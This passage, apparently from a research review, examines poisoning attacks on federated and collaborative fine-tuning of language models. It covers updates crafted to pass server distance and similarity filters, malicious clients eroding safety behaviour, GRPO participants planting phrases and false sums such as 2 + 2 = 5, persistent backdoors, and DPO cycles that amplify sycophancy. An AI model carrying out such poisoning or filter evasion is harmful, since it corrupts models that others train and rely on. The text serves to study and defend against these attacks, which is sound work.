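Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, designed an attack to get past checks on distance and similarity. The attacker sees some of the honest clients' updates, knows the server's thresholds, and tries to raise the global model's loss. The malicious update must stay within a set distance of the global update, and its cosine similarity to honest updates must stay below a ceiling, whereas BAPerturb sets a floor. The attack uses a ceiling because a server may discard clients whose updates are suspiciously similar.

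The attack represents adapter parameters as points in a graph and links those that vary together across honest updates. A neural network learns this pattern and produces a starting update with similar correlations. The attacker then adjusts that update to do more damage within the limits.

The resulting updates overlapped with honest ones in both distance and similarity, whereas LIE's updates lay much closer to the global update than honest ones did and resembled the other updates more. Cai and colleagues infer from the overlap that their attack would get past a filter on the server, but they did not run one. They also did not test the attack against a trained classifier like Tao and colleagues'.

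### Does the damage grow with more rounds?

Few federated experiments on language models measure how the damage changes over time. Cai and colleagues plotted accuracy over 50 rounds, with two malicious clients and five honest ones. On news classification, their attack reduced accuracy by about 10% for DistilBERT (67 million parameters), 26% for Pythia (160 million) and 6% for Qwen2.5 (500 million).

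They describe the damage as progressive, because each round starts from the model damaged in the previous round. But the attackers took part throughout, and the limits on their updates apply to one round at a time. Stopping the attack halfway, as the backdoor studies do, would have shown how much damage the model retained.

Their results are also inconsistent on whether larger adapters help the attacker. On a second dataset, DistilBERT's accuracy under attack fell from 63.3% with rank-8 adapters to 52.6% when clients trained every parameter. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 60.2% as the rank increased from 8 to 256.

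Ma and colleagues come closer to testing accumulation. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four safety topics in turn, for 100 rounds each, and carried the adapter over from one topic to the next. Three of the ten clients were malicious throughout. The table gives the share of safe responses under plain averaging, with the topics in two different orders.

| Rounds completed | Order 1: first topic | Order 1: all topics so far | Order 2: first topic | Order 2: all topics so far |
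| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 41.3% | 41.3% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 200 | 41.7% | 59.4% | 66.4% | 65.5% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 42.9% | 69.5% | 61.2% |
| 400 | 40.3% | 52.6% | 73.2% | 56.1% |

The steady fall in the last column mostly reflects low scores on the later topics rather than accumulation. On the first topic, the score recovered from 66.4% to 73.2% while the poisoning continued. In the other order, the first topic's score was almost the same after 400 rounds as after 100. Four times as many poisoned rounds therefore did not make the model steadily less safe. The damage may have levelled off, as Hu and Duan's theory of continual learning would predict for a constant shift, or honest clients' training on new topics may have repaired some of it. Ma and colleagues report no run without malicious clients, so we cannot tell how much of each low score the poisoning caused.

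One of their comparisons suggests that the damage is reversible. With Tao and colleagues' shadow defence, the first topic's score was 48.3% after 100 rounds but 96.0% after 200, although the same three clients were still malicious. Once the defence excluded most of their updates, honest training apparently restored the model's safety. The honest clients' data included harmful requests with safe answers, so they trained the model in the behaviour that the attack had removed. Training on ordinary conversations might repair much less of the damage.

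After all four topics in the first order, Ma and colleagues' defence averaged 96.0%, compared with 95.3% for the shadow defence. The malicious data changed from topic to topic, but Ma and colleagues note that they did not test attackers who adapt to the defence or coordinate with each other.

### Repeated preference training

Clearer evidence of growth over time comes from models that train on their own outputs. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) first used a small set of examples to give a model a trait, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism. In each later cycle they trained on text from the previous version, and another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than at the start.

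When each cycle fine-tuned the original model to imitate the previous version's text, the trait usually persisted or faded. It grew in only 12 of the 270 runs that trained on documents. Growth was also rare with chat answers, and small changes could prevent it. In one case, starting with 24 examples led to strong growth, while starting with 26 led to decay.

Results differed with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Roe and colleagues took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. The trait grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous model, but it mostly stopped growing when each cycle restarted from the original.

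Restarting discards the accumulated sum of updates, so only the data can carry the trait forward. The preference pairs also keep the direction of training fairly constant, because every cycle pushes the model away from the same original model. This tests accumulation directly, but not malicious updates. Every preference favoured the newest model, whereas an attacker might control only 1% of the ratings, and their effect could be lost among honest preferences. The main DPO experiments used a model with four billion parameters and 12 test questions per trait.

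*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) studies an attacker who plants a backdoor once, before later clean fine-tuning. A backdoor in a mathematics task kept its full success rate through that later training. The experiment measures persistence, which a slow attack needs, but not accumulation.

### Rewarding the attacker's text

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied participants who train together by exchanging text instead of parameter updates. Each participant's model answers mathematics or coding problems, and every participant trains on all the answers. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each answer to a problem by a fixed rule, mainly whether the result is correct, and computes

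advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely, and every word in an answer gets the same advantage. So if a malicious participant adds an irrelevant phrase to a correct answer, training reinforces the phrase along with the solution.

Suppose a group has 12 answers, three of them malicious and correct, and the honest models solve the problem in three of their nine attempts. The six correct answers each have an advantage of 1, and the six wrong answers each have −1. Half of the answers that training reinforces are therefore malicious, although malicious answers make up only a quarter of the group.

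When one in four participants was malicious and the models had 1.5 billion parameters, the phrase appeared in almost all of the honest models' answers after 40 rounds. A false sum, 2 + 2 = 5, levelled off at about 90%. These curves, averaged over five runs, show the behaviour building up under a continuing attack, but not whether it would fade after the attacker left. The scoring rule would do little to remove the phrase, which lies in a flat direction, in the terms used for federated training, because a correct answer earns the same score with or without it.

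A defence that changed the scoring supports this explanation. Blagoev and colleagues had a larger model judge every answer and gave suspicious ones a score of zero. The false sum still spread until about round 50, after which the honest models unlearned it. The judge also rejected about a quarter of good honest solutions, and it did not stop an attacker who submitted correct but needlessly long answers.

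The malicious share mattered less when participants chose their own problems and supplied every answer to them, because malicious answers were then not grouped with honest ones. When everyone answered the same problems, the attack failed at very low shares. The attack also worked on models with three billion parameters, but much stronger models might be harder to influence on problems they can already solve. If the honest models in the example solved the problem in eight of nine attempts, the malicious answers would make up 27% of the correct ones, and each malicious answer's advantage would fall from 1 to 0.3.
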